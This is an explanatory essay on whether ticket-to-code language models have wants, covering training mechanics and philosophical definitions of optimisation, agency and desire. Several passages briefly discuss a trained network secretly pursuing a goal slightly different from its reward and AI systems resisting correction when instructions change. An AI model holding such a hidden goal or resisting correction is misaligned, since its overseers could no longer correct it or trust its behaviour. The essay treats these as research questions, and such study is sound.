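# Do language models trained to turn tickets into code want anything, and can hill-climbing produce general intelligence?

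## What a ticket-to-code model is and which questions it raises

A ticket-to-code model is a language model that takes a software ticket (a bug report or feature request) and writes the code change that resolves it. Developers make one by taking a model that already predicts text and training it further on past tickets, each paired with the change a programmer made. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a ticket is called an "issue" and a proposed change is called a "pull request". For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 19,000 linked pairs from 37 Python projects to train an early ticket-to-code model, SWE-Llama. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports more than two million training samples built from such pairs.

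Arguments about these models tend to conflate two claims: that the models are agents with wants, and that hill-climbing, a blind search by small improvements, can produce general intelligence. Both claims depend on details of how training works.

### Tokens, generation and pretraining

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is one token and "bestest" is several. Code is split the same way, so a function name like `find_by_email` may be four or five tokens.

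A single run of the model only produces probabilities for the next token. The network takes the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A small program outside the network draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The standard name for models that generate text this way is autoregressive (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Because the draw is usually random, the same ticket can lead to different code each time.

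The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them. Pretraining sets the weights by running the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This can teach the network about more than language. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that correctly continues "The square root of 4 is" has picked up some mathematics.

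A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably do what a user asks. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany, as if the text were a list of quiz questions. Given a ticket, such a model might write another ticket. Jimenez and colleagues had a similar problem with CodeLlama, the model they started from. When asked for edits to a whole project, it typically produced placeholders or unrelated code.

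### One training pair

Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the model to reproduce given answers, token by token. Here is an invented pair of the kind a ticket-to-code model learns from. The ticket:

> Login fails when the email address ends in a space. I typed my address, hit the space bar by accident, and entered the right password. I got "No account with that address".

The relevant file, as it stood when the ticket came in:

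```python
def log_in(email, password):
    user = users.find_by_email(email)
    if user is None:
        raise LoginError("No account with that address")
    return user.check(password)
```

And the patch, which is the usual format for a code change:

```
--- a/login.py
+++ b/login.py
@@ -1,5 +1,5 @@
 def log_in(email, password):
-    user = users.find_by_email(email)
+    user = users.find_by_email(email.strip())
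     if user is None:
         raise LoginError("No account with that address")
     return user.check(password)
```

The patch removes the line marked with a minus sign and adds the line marked with a plus sign. The function `strip()` removes spaces from both ends of a piece of text, so the lookup now finds the account. The ticket and the file form the prompt, and the patch is the answer.

Real pairs are messier. In the test set that Jimenez and colleagues built, the average fix touches about 33 lines, in codebases that average 438,000 lines, so someone has to choose which files go into the prompt. That choice affects what the model learns. In early experiments for *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) noticed that their models learned to edit every file they received when the prompts contained only the files the developer had changed. They fixed this by adding related files that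 the developer hadn't changed.

### The loss, and one step of training

Training needs a number for how badly the model is doing, and this number is the loss. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the patch. The next-token loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the patch and the logarithm is the natural one. Each term is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Jurafsky and Martin divide the sum by the number of tokens, which changes its scale but not what counts as an improvement on a given patch. The prompt contributes nothing: the fine-tuning recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the loss to zero on every token outside the answer, so the model learns to answer tickets and not to write them.

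The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so L is also −log of the probability that the model would write the developer's whole patch exactly. Lowering L makes that patch more likely. At every position, the training program gives the model the developer's earlier tokens, even if the model would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing, and it means the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during supervised fine-tuning. The training program also doesn't run any code, so L doesn't depend on whether a user can log in.

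We can work one step by hand if we assume that only two tokens could follow `users.find_by_email(email` in the new line: `.strip`, which the developer wrote, and `)`, which would leave the bug in place. If both have a logit of 0, each has a probability of 0.5, and the loss at this position is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each number moved a little. It then subtracts from each number its slope times a step size, called the learning rate. With z for the logit of `.strip` and w for the logit of `)`, the loss is −z + log(eᶻ + eʷ). Its slope with respect to z is p(`.strip`) − 1 = −0.5, and its slope with respect to w is p(`)`) = +0.5. With a learning rate of 1, z rises to 0.5 and w falls to −0.5.

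| | logit of `.strip` | logit of `)` | p(`.strip`) | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| After one step | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| After a second step | 0.769 | −0.769 | 0.823 | 0.195 |

The second step gains less than the first because the slope shrinks as the error does.

In a real network, gradient descent changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the weights. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step taken for the login ticket slightly changes what it would write for a payroll ticket or a poem. Training on a narrow set of tickets could therefore affect what the model does well outside that set, and researchers have tested whether it does.

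A ticket-to-code model's fine-tuning set can also be very small compared with its pretraining data. Jimenez and colleagues dropped examples longer than 30,000 tokens, which left about 10,000 examples, so SWE-Llama's fine-tuning set held at most about 300 million tokens. Dolma, an open collection of English pretraining text described by Jurafsky and Martin, has three trillion tokens, ten thousand times as many. Pretraining probably determines most of what such a model is like.

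### Reinforcement learning

Many coding models are trained further with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own output. The model writes several patches for a ticket, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so what the model learns depends on the scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues used a scoring method that needs little computing power. A patch in the wrong format scores −1, and any other patch scores between 0 and 1 according to how closely its text matches the developer's. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* describes a set-up that needs more computing power, with tens of thousands of sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a software project where the model can run commands and a program can run the tests.

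The login ticket shows how differently these rules can score a patch. One alternative patch uses `email.rstrip()`, which removes spaces only at the end, and it fixes the bug. Another uses `email.strip` without the brackets, so the lookup receives a function instead of an address and nobody can log in. Both differ from the developer's patch by a character or two, and a text comparison gives both a score just under 1, but only the first passes a test that tries to log in. If training ever gives a model something like a want for working software, a score that depends on the software working seems a more likely cause than a score for resemblance, though whether it has that effect is an empirical question.

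### Why gradient descent is hill-climbing

Hill-climbing is search that improves a candidate by small local changes, without looking ahead. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* uses the broader term "local search". Her simplest version searches for a noughts and crosses strategy without anyone needing to know how to play well. It starts with a random strategy, changes a few of its moves at random, keeps the new version if it beats the old one, and repeats.

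Gradient descent fits the hill-climbing pattern. The candidate is a setting of the weights, the local change is a small step, and the measure of improvement is the loss. Lower loss is better, so the search goes downhill. Lecture slides from Wellesley College illustrate this with someone in a canyon who looks for the steepest way down and goes that way. Gradient descent is more efficient than Cotra's game-player because random changes to billions of weights would almost never help, while calculus gives the best direction for all of them at once.

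Gradient descent differs slightly from strict hill-climbing. A strict hill-climber checks each change and rejects the bad ones. Gradient descent doesn't check its steps, and it estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, so a step can make the model worse overall. It still counts as hill-climbing for this report's purposes because each step depends only on the slope at the current position, and it doesn't trade a worse model now for a better one later.

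### What might be doing the wanting

"Does it want anything?" could be a question about the training process, the trained model, or the model together with the software around it, and the answer may differ for each.

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss, so if anything has the goal "predict the developer's next token", the training process is the most natural candidate. But this process acts only on weights. It never opens a repository, and it ends before the first customer's ticket arrives. Even if the training process had this goal, the trained model might not, just as greyhounds bred for speed might not care about being fast.

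When the trained model answers once, its weights no longer change. It takes in a ticket and a file and produces a patch. If the patch has the missing-brackets mistake, no error message comes back and there is no second attempt. There is still some room for correction within the answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. Wei and colleagues print an answer from their model that considers one cause of a bug, rejects it, and moves on to another.

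A program called a harness runs the model repeatedly, executes the commands it writes and feeds the results back. For the login ticket, the model might write a command to search for the login code, then a patch, then a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the failure message to the text and the model writes a new patch. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey of 133 studies, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrast systems like this with fixed pipelines, in which a designer has set the order of steps (find the fault, repair it, check the repair). They call the systems without a fixed order agents, as engineers generally do. The term describes a design and leaves open whether the system meets any stricter definition of agency.

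The weights can be exactly the same in the one-shot case and in the harness, but only the harness gives the model an obstacle in the outside world to get around. This makes it harder to say where the persistence comes from. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* describes a tool that takes a work item, drafts a plan, writes code and feeds messages from compilers and other checking tools back in until the code passes, with an engineer approving the plan and the code. The loop that repeats these steps could be a few lines of ordinary code. The model needs it to receive the error messages, but the loop would repeat to no purpose if the model ignored them, so at least some of the steering comes from the combination of the two.

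### Two claims that need separate arguments

The first claim, which this report calls the wanting claim, is that ticket-to-code models are agents with wants. It is about particular systems, and anyone who makes it needs to say which of these candidates has the wants, and in what sense.

The hill-climbing claim is that search by small local improvements can produce general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Because the claim is only about what is possible, a single example would establish it. Its supporters cite natural selection, which produced human beings without planning.

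Even if they are right about that, a ticket-to-code model could turn out to be a huge store of remembered fixes plus some rules for adapting them, with nothing in it that anyone would call a want. What is inside the model doesn't change how humans evolved, so the hill-climbing claim can be true while the wanting claim is false.

The claim that hill-climbing can produce general intelligence implies that a ticket-to-code model wants something only if we add two premises. The first is that this model's training run could produce general intelligence, given its loss, data and network size. Gradient descent can also fit a straight line to temperature and ice cream sales, and the result is just two numbers, a slope and an intercept. Even if a method can produce a mind in some cases, that is little evidence about what it produced in a given case.

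The other missing premise is that general intelligence brings wants with it. What a system can do is different from what it wants, meaning what it steers towards. Humans evolved both general intelligence and wants, which suggests a link, but one case can't show that the two always occur together. A system could also keep editing code until the tests pass, which is a want in a thin behavioural sense, and be hopeless at everything else. Showing that a ticket-to-code model lacks general intelligence would therefore not show that it wants nothing.

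If selection for reproduction produced minds, a simple procedure can produce something complicated. The hill-climbing claim therefore weakens the common argument that training can't produce anything like a mind because it only adjusts numbers to reduce a prediction error. This leaves open the possibility that a ticket-to-code model has wants, but doesn't make it likely.

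## What separates an optimiser from an agent

An optimiser is a process that reliably moves something towards states that rank high on some measure. Under natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Gradient descent moves a network's weights towards lower loss. A route-finding algorithm compares routes through a road network and returns the fastest. Few people would call any of these an agent.

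If optimising were enough for agency, all three would be agents. Researchers disagree about what else an agent needs. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the disagreement back to 1995, when the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings described a weak notion of agency (autonomy, perception, social ability and initiative towards goals) and a stronger one that adds states like belief and intention. They wrote that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". It still does, but some later definitions are precise enough to apply to a particular system.

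### Comparing candidates and acting once

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process that are both called optimisers. A selection process builds a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. A bad candidate wastes only time, because only the final output matters. A control process runs only once, in a changing world. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its course but can't go back to try a different flight path.

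A phone's navigation app uses both selection and control. Before the trip, it selects a route by comparing many and picking the fastest. During the trip, it exercises control by giving new directions after a missed turn, but it can't recover the time lost to the mistake.

A selection process's performance is easier to measure than a controller's. The candidates in a selection process are explicitly available, so we can compare its output with one chosen at random. A controller such as the missile takes only one path, so we have to decide what would have happened otherwise, and the missile's design doesn't determine which alternatives to count. A controller also doesn't need to represent its target. Demski gives the example of plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any apparent internal representation of a target.

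Selection and control are often nested. A chess program is a controller because every move in a real game is final, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Selection processes also build controllers, as natural selection did with animals. A learned optimiser is a trained network that runs its own search for outputs that score well on an objective it represents. Identifying one requires evidence from inside the network. Demski thinks systems become agent-like before they reach that stage.

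Training a ticket-to-code model selects among settings of its weights. In a harness, the model works mostly as a controller. If it deletes a file, the file is gone for every later step unless something restores it. But a harness can also have the model write ten patches and keep the one that passes the most tests, in which case some of the result's quality comes from the filter.

Demski describes selection and control as two rough clusters and admits to being somewhat confused about the distinction. One attempt to sharpen it is to define selection as a process where only the end result matters, and control as one where every intermediate outcome matters. Natural selection is a counterexample because it is obviously selection, yet it has no final output and every candidate is an organism that actually lives or dies.

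### Optimisation as robust convergence

We can also define optimisation without looking at how a system works inside. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint calls a physical system an optimising system if it tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The slope is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001. Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates keep rising to 1.414. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable like this while they were running.

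The basin is smaller than Flint says, since it doesn't include every number the computer can store. If we overwrite x with −1, the program converges on −1.414. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops. At 100 the step is so large that the next estimate is about −3,899, and the estimates keep growing in magnitude after that. This isn't a problem for the definition, because Flint also holds that every basin has an edge.

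The definition is broad enough to include a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it, although a small barrier is enough to stop it. If we add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, since nudging one changes where they all end up. A tree counts as an optimising system because it can grow back after someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk, but Flint excludes trees from the class of goal-directed agents.

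Two of the properties Flint uses to compare optimising systems seem closer to agency. One is whether we can divide the system into a part that optimises and a part being optimised. We can for a robot moving a vase, but not for a tree. The other is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else, while giving a tree differently shaped leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells. A ticket-to-code model in a harness is very easy to redirect, because we only have to change the ticket.

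Flint counts a network that recognises faces in a single pass as an AI system but not an optimising system. A ticket-to-code model that answers once is similar, except that it runs once per token, so someone can interfere between tokens. Suppose someone changes `strip` to `split` in a half-written patch. The model can't delete the mistake, but it may add a line that repairs the damage, or it may continue without repairing it. In a harness, a failing test would give the model another chance, so robust convergence is much more plausible there.

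The definition also excludes some things that look like optimisation. A program can find the minimum of x² − 6x + 9 by setting the derivative, 2x − 6, to zero and returning 3. It solves an optimisation problem, but it doesn't make a series of improving guesses that someone could disturb.

### Bottle caps and livers

On a simpler definition, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Daniel Filan gives two counterexamples in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than there would be without it, but it's just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan would be dead and earning nothing without his liver, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

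A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run. Like the liver, it can be necessary for a result without working towards it. Many projects would pass none of their tests without a compiler, but nobody thinks the compiler is working to close tickets. So even if more tickets get resolved with a model than without one, that doesn't show that the model is optimising for resolving tickets.

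Filan later argued, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the simple definition also wrongly excludes some real optimisers. This could happen if a backup coding system takes over whenever the main one stops. Removing the main system would then make no difference to how many tickets get resolved, even though it had been resolving them all.

Flint answers both original counterexamples. The bottle cap is not an optimising system under his definition because the target states are the same as the starting states, and water that gets out has no tendency to go back in. In the liver example, the person and the economy together form an optimising system, but asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

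The bottle-cap answer works. The liver answer is less satisfying if we want to know whether the model or the harness is responsible for the steering, because accepting it means dropping that question.

Filan would prefer a definition based on internal workings, so that someone could tell whether an algorithm was an optimiser by reading it, without running it. He worries that a developer might train a network to score well on some reward without realising that the network runs a search of its own, aimed at something slightly different. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that he knew of no satisfactory definition.

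### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict some things by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the intentional stance. For other things, like falling stones, physics works better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A device model is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent model consists of a goal and a rate of mistakes in pursuing it. If we start with even odds between the two kinds of model, Bayes' rule gives

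P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

where each term on the right averages over many possible goals or many possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. In the agent models, the triangle chose moves that led to one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one in favour of an agent. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, so a system can be an agent on this definition without being very good at reaching its goal. A rule for turning at walls predicted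 wall-following better than any of the goals did, even though the behaviour looked purposeful.

A thermostat is a borderline case of agency, since "if it's too cold, turn on the heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Orseau and colleagues see a stronger case for agency in the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. This network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

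A ticket-to-code model that answers once can be described briefly without mentioning a goal. The same reasoning seems to make it an agent, because "it's trying to fix the bug" is much shorter than a list of billions of weights. But "it writes what a programmer on this project would probably write" is also short, and it describes a mapping from inputs to outputs. The two descriptions usually predict the same patch, but they differ when the programmers have bad habits. If the programmers often forget to close files, the first description predicts that the model will close them, while the second predicts that it will often leave them open.

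Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake something useful by accident for an agent. Filan objects to definitions of this general kind because they fail for anyone with the source code, who can compute what the system will do without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows.

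### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a plug would, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

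The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenter then changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this from repeated trials. If the mouse switches to the left, it was choosing right because of where that led. If it keeps going right, it was probably following a habit.

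Similar experiments can show which outcome the mouse is after. The experimenter can stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. We could do the same with a coding system whose patches developers accept when the tests pass. If acceptance no longer depends on the tests but the system still adapts to whatever makes the tests pass, passing them is a target in its own right.

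The answer also depends on which process adapts. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, while the policy it produces generally isn't, because nothing updates it after training. In their view, simple agents "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

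For a ticket-to-code model, the adapting could happen in several places. Imagine that the function `strip()` removed tabs but not spaces, so the developer's patch for the login bug no longer worked. Supervised fine-tuning on the same patches would produce exactly the same model, because the training program never runs the code. If `strip()` had always worked this way, the developers would have written different patches and the model would have learned those, but the developers would have done the adapting. Reinforcement learning that runs the tests would adapt by itself, because patches that relied on `strip()` would fail.

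The running system might also adapt, by something like deliberation. A model in a harness could try `strip()`, read in the test output that the space is still there, and write its own code to remove it, all with the same weights. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because they adapt when someone tells them about a change, for example in words. If telling a person is a fair test, then showing a model an error message should be too, even if the model's policy is a fixed function from text to actions and only the text has changed. How often real models adapt like this is an empirical question.

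In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) set aside how a machine was made and ask whether someone could consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a hidden environment in which it is solving a decision problem. But even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences that environment, so passing this test doesn't show that a machine can act on the real world, for example by resolving a ticket.

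### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but their answer is a matter of degree. We pick a possible goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a value. Then we predict the system's choices on the assumption that it pursues this goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better this predicts the choices than assuming that they are completely random. For one decision with n options, it is

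score = max over β of E[log p(action)] + log n

where p(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action), and E averages over what the system actually does. The number β stands for competence: 0 means random choice, a large positive value means almost always taking the best option, and a negative value means tending to take the worst. The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms and use the same β throughout.

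Suppose a system must choose between two edits to the login code. One fixes the bug and has a utility of +1. The other leaves the bug in place and has a utility of −1. The system picks the fix 90% of the time. The best β predicts this frequency, so e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.9, which gives β = log 3, or about 1.10. The average log probability is then 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325, which is 0.368 nats higher than the log 0.5 = −0.693 from random guessing.

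| How often the system picks the fix | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.368 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.693 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.368 |

In the last row, a system that leaves the bug in place 90% of the time gets the same score as one that fixes it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failing so consistently is just as unlikely to be an accident. Anyone who dislikes it can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

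The score doesn't change if we double all the utilities, and it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. Its maximum rises with the number of decisions. Twenty choices between two options could score up to 13.9 nats, so a long run in a harness isn't directly comparable with a single choice.

Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area and measured how goal-directed the optimal policies were for each version. The scores fell as the area grew, because more policies would have done well anyway. Similarly, if almost any patch would pass a set of tests, passing them is little evidence that a model is aiming to.

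We also have to choose which outcome to measure. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the maximum score if we invent a utility function that rewards exactly those answers. An outcome like "the user can log in" avoids this problem.

A high goal-directedness score may not show which outcome the system is aiming at. If a patch can affect customers only through the released code, the system must score at least as high for aiming at the state of that code as for aiming at the customers' happiness. MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this. The score also covers only the situations tested, so it can't show what the system would do in new ones.

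### Five systems compared

The table applies these definitions to five systems. Some verdicts come from the sources, including Demski's on the thermostat, natural selection and gradient descent, and those of Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. on the thermostat. Most of the others are inferences from the definitions, and readers could reasonably dispute them.

| System | Selection or control? | Robust convergence? | Agent or device? | Adapts if its actions have different effects? | Goal-directedness score |
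|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Control | Yes, together with the room | Borderline | No, but its designers would | High for keeping the room near the set temperature |
| Natural selection | Selection | Yes, while the environment is stable | Probably a device: a short rule covers which traits spread | Yes, over generations | Above zero for reproduction, if we count traits as choices |
| Gradient descent | Selection | Yes, within its basin | Device: the update rule predicts every step | Yes for effects on the loss; for effects on software, only if training runs the code | High for low loss |
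| Ticket-to-code model answering once | Closer to control: one answer, no retry | Mostly no | Unclear: imitation predicts about as well as a goal | Generally no, unless the prompt describes the change | High for fixing bugs, if its patches usually work |
| The same model in a harness | Control, plus selection if the harness filters patches | Yes, if it recovers from failed tests | Agent, if it reaches the goal by varied routes | Yes, if it changes its approach when commands behave differently | High for passing tests, if the tests are hard to pass |

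The thermostat fares well under definitions based only on its behaviour with its actual heater. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would always respond to cold by making the room colder. Its goal-directedness score would still be high, because the score doesn't distinguish perfect success from perfect failure. The causal definition of Kenton and colleagues excludes the thermostat because it also covers behaviour with the rewired heater.

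That definition also most readily counts natural selection and gradient descent as agents, because they change course when the effects change. Most people would still hesitate to call them agents, and Demski's distinction may explain why. Both are selection processes, and we mostly use "agent" for controllers, which must continue from the results of each action. A reasonable working definition of an agent is a controller that adapts its actions to their effects. The thermostat meets only half of this working definition, because it controls the temperature but doesn't adapt to a rewired heater. The definition leaves open whether an agent must care about or feel anything, which theories of desire disagree about.

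The definitions give different verdicts on the model that answers once because they use different baselines. MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random choice as an explanation of behaviour, and a huge store of remembered fixes would easily do better than random choice. Orseau and colleagues compare a goal with the best rule that doesn't mention one, and imitating programmers is a strong alternative of that kind.

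The model in a harness looks most like an agent, but some of its persistence comes from the loop. We could find out how much the model contributes by changing what its commands do, such as making the usual test command list the project's files instead. A model that adapted to feedback would notice the missing test results and look for another way to run the tests, rather than carry on as before.

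## What it takes to want something

People use the word "want" for anything from persistent behaviour to a feeling of longing. On the least demanding accounts, wanting depends only on what a system does. Others add conditions about its inner workings, history or feelings. A ticket-to-code model can meet some of these conditions while failing others.

### Wanting as persistence

Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. We might think so if one ejected the oranges we had put in, loaded itself with apples from the pantry and plugged itself in, even if we knew nothing about its insides. Some AI safety researchers define wanting by this kind of behaviour. A system has a behavioural want for an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. A chess program has a behavioural want for checkmate because it tends to reach checkmate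 whatever the opponent plays. A psychological want is an internal state that plays the role of desire, and some philosophers add that it must involve caring or feeling.

The same researchers argue that behavioural wanting and success at long tasks are nearly the same thing. A large software project runs into problems that nobody listed at the start, such as a library that has changed or a colleague's code that doesn't work. To finish reliably, a system must return to the same target after each problem instead of drifting to a new one. It would therefore be very surprising if systems got good at long projects without showing more behavioural wanting.

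This argument leaves open what the target is. A coding system that finishes long projects might be steering towards working software, passing tests, a reviewer's approval, or some mixture of things that correlated with reward in training. The researchers who make the argument expect a mixture and doubt that it would match what the developers intended.

Critics reply that being good at achieving an outcome is different from wanting it. A system that gives excellent answers to "Which action would let the most users log in?" may be just as good at answering "Which action would lock the most users out?" If so, it is skilled at working out consequences, but the target comes from the question. A developer could connect the system to a computer, ask the first question over and over, and get persistent steering towards successful logins until the question changed.

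Defenders answer that the world is too complicated for a plan made in advance. A chess program can't list all its moves before the game, because it would have to cover every possible reply, so something has to keep thinking during the game. But that only shows that someone has to keep asking the program for its next move. Critics also point out that short-term aims can add up to long-term results. A developer could train a model for six-month projects by having a person rate each hour of work on how promising it looks. The model might then aim only for a good rating each hour.

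The critics seem right that success at long tasks doesn't show whether the model itself wants something or whether the want exists only in the model together with an instruction that someone can change. This matters most for the worry that AI systems will resist correction, because resisting would require a goal that stays the same when the instructions change.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance, which Orseau and colleagues turned into a calculation, is also an account of what beliefs and desires are. If the stance predicts a system's behaviour well, that system is, in Dennett's words, "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) group this view with the philosopher Donald Davidson's similar one under the name interpretationism. An interpretationist doesn't need to know how the system works inside, because everything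 relevant shows in its behaviour, including what it says.

To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, Dennett requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain a thing's behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a pocket calculator fails this test. Saying that it wants to get its sums right adds nothing to our predictions, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. But saying that a chess program is trying to capture the queen often helps us predict its moves.

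Chatbots are harder to judge. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein examine how language models behave in games, where a player with a goal should make a series of moves that serve it. They find the behaviour suggestive of the rich plans that real beliefs and desires would produce, but call the data "not decisive".

A language model's output is also full of other people's talk about wanting, so when a coding model writes "I want to find out why the lookup fails", it may only be repeating a phrase that programmers use. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the view that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, transmit content without creating any. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. They then raise the problem that models seem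 able to refer to things that no earlier text referred to. A coding model arguably does this when it names a function it has just written. We could explain such cases by attributing to the model beliefs and intentions of its own, and an interpretationist can do that without claiming that it is conscious.

David Chalmers sets aside whether such desires are real by talking about "quasi-desires", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as having the desire. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that chatbots have at least quasi-desires, and that these belong to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If so, any quasi-desires in a ticket-to-code system would belong to a separate quasi-agent for each ticket, which would last as long as that ticket's thread.

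DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to AI systems. The objection is most convincing for a model that answers once, since imitation explains its patches about as well as a desire does. It is weaker for a system that tries four different ways of running the tests after the usual command breaks. A rule about imitating programmers could still cover that behaviour, but it would have to be much more complicated.

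### Desire as an inner state with a job to do

Many philosophers define a desire by what it does in combination with beliefs. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, says that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, a model that wrongly believes the login code is in `accounts.py` might edit the wrong file and still desire to fix the login. Stalnaker also defines belief in terms of desire, so we have to work out a system's beliefs and desires together. Other philosophers add that a desire directs attention, so that someone who wants the login to work notices the line of the error log that mentions logins.

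Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents" already have such states. These are language models inside a program that stores observations, plans and goals as text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5. One character's starting description included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. The program fed this goal into the character's daily planning, together with its important memories. The character then invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into the plan. Little besides the party connects these conversations.

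In a harness, the ticket plays a similar role. It stays in the text the model reads before each command and influences which files the model opens and which errors it follows up. The model that answers once also reads the ticket before writing each token, but it has much less behaviour for a goal to organise.

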